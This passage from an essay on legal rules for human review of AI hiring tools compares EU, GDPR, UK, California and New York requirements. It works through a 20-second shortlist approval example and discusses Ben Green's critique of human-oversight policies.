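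An employer can therefore avoid the New York law by deciding that its recruiters give the score less weight. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because outsiders can't see whether an employer uses such a tool or how much weight it gives the score. The European approach makes this kind of avoidance harder because it classifies a tool by its purpose.

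### What the reviewer needs

| | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Competence and training, including the tool's limits | To disregard or reverse the output | Not mentioned, though "support" could include it | What is needed to interpret the output |
| GDPR, as read in the 2018 guidelines | Competence to change the decision | To change the decision | Not mentioned | All relevant data |
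| UK, as read in the regulator's earlier guidance | Competence to disagree | To go against the recommendation | Not mentioned | All available input data and other relevant factors |
| California | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | Not mentioned | The output and other relevant information |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time, which is understandable because a reviewer might need ten seconds for one case and an hour for another. But a company can't expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data in less time than it takes to read it.

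The rules are also vague about which kind of expertise matters. California's test requires the reviewer to understand the tool's output but doesn't mention experience in hiring or lending. A new recruiter may be able to explain what a score of 82 means but not recognise a good candidate whom the tool scored at 40.

### A shortlist approved in 20 seconds

Suppose an AI tool ranks 200 job applicants and puts ten on a shortlist. The recruiter reads the ten names and approves the list in 20 seconds. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took about 20 seconds per application without AI, so reviewing all 200 applications at that pace would take about 67 minutes.

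The AI Act classes the tool as high-risk regardless of how long the recruiter spends on review. From December 2027, the employer must assign someone competent and trained to oversee it, unless the exemption for older tools applies. A 20-second review would not automatically break the rules, but it would be harder to defend if the provider instructed recruiters to open some of the rejected applications, because the employer must follow the provider's instructions.

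Under the GDPR, a court could well decide that software alone rejected the other 190 people, because the recruiter looked at no information about them. The employer would then need one of the three exceptions. The 2018 guidelines accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need automated sifting before it can offer anyone a contract. An employer with 200 applications would struggle to make that argument, because a person could read them all in a morning.

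In Britain the employer could probably continue, as long as the tool didn't use sensitive data, but would have to let rejected applicants respond and contest the decision. In California the recruiter might have enough knowledge and authority but would fail the test for not analysing anything. The New York law would apply too, because the score alone decided who got through.

Now suppose the recruiter spends five minutes on each of the ten shortlisted applications. This 50-minute review may reveal an unsuitable candidate, but it leaves out the 190 rejected applicants, who have the most reason to complain. Reading the 20 rejected applications that came closest to the shortlist would be more useful, but the employer would still have to treat the other 170 rejections as automated.

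### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule an algorithm, and some require staff involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms well, which Green thinks is wrong. The experiments in which reviewers miss a tool's errors are considerable evidence for his view.

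If people can't reliably check an AI tool's output, a rule that requires them to do so gives false reassurance. An organisation can adopt a flawed tool and answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks every decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, even though somebody else chose the tool.

In the recruitment example, a personnel director may have bought the software and given each recruiter 40 shortlists to approve before lunch. If a rejected applicant complains, the records will show that the recruiter approved the list. They may not show who set the workload that made a proper review impossible.

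Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before seeking public review and approval of the plan. Businesses have no obvious equivalent of public approval, but a regulator could still ask them for the evidence.

His claim about people's abilities is too strong if it means that review never helps. Review did help in the vending machine and loan experiments, but staff there had a reasonable chance of improving on the tool. A legal requirement to involve a person doesn't guarantee that chance. The AI Act and California's rules are better than a requirement only to involve someone, but they mostly specify what the reviewer should have, such as training and authority, and don't address how many errors the reviewer catches.

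### Review for other reasons

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes several roles for humans besides catching errors, including justifying a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and taking responsibility for the result. A reviewer who is poor at spotting errors may still be good at some of these.

The right to contest a decision can also improve accuracy, because the person affected often knows something the software doesn't. Suppose the tool wrongly rejected 10 of the 190 applicants. A recruiter who rechecks 12 of the 190 at random will find, on average, fewer than one of those mistakes (12 × 10/190 = 0.6). If 12 people appeal instead, and 4 of them were wrongly rejected, the recruiter can find up to 4 mistakes by rechecking the same number of applications. Applicants who appeal also give reasons, such as a year of parental leave that the software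 treated as unemployment.

But in this example, six of the ten wrongly rejected people never appeal. People need to know that software was involved and roughly why it rejected them. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data. A false reason makes an appeal almost useless, and the German bank's consultants, who could not overrule the AI, sometimes invented explanations.

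Accountability is a weaker reply to Green if it only means that someone's name is on the form. The AI Act does somewhat better because it places its duties on the companies that make and use the tool rather than on the individual reviewer. A regulator could therefore hold the employer responsible for giving the recruiter too little support, though the employer could still blame the recruiter internally.

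Another response is to accept much of Green's criticism and ask companies to prove that their oversight works. But according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams often assume that an organisational chart is enough to document human oversight. Article 14 requires tools that people can oversee "effectively", which could support a demand for test results, but no harmonised standard yet explains how to measure effectiveness.

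As with an agent's requests, an employer could plant test cases. For example, it could add ten strong but fictitious applications to the rejected pile and count how many the recruiter moves to the shortlist. A recruiter who approves the shortlist in 20 seconds would move none. The employer would then have to give recruiters more time, change how they review applications or stop claiming that a person makes the decision.
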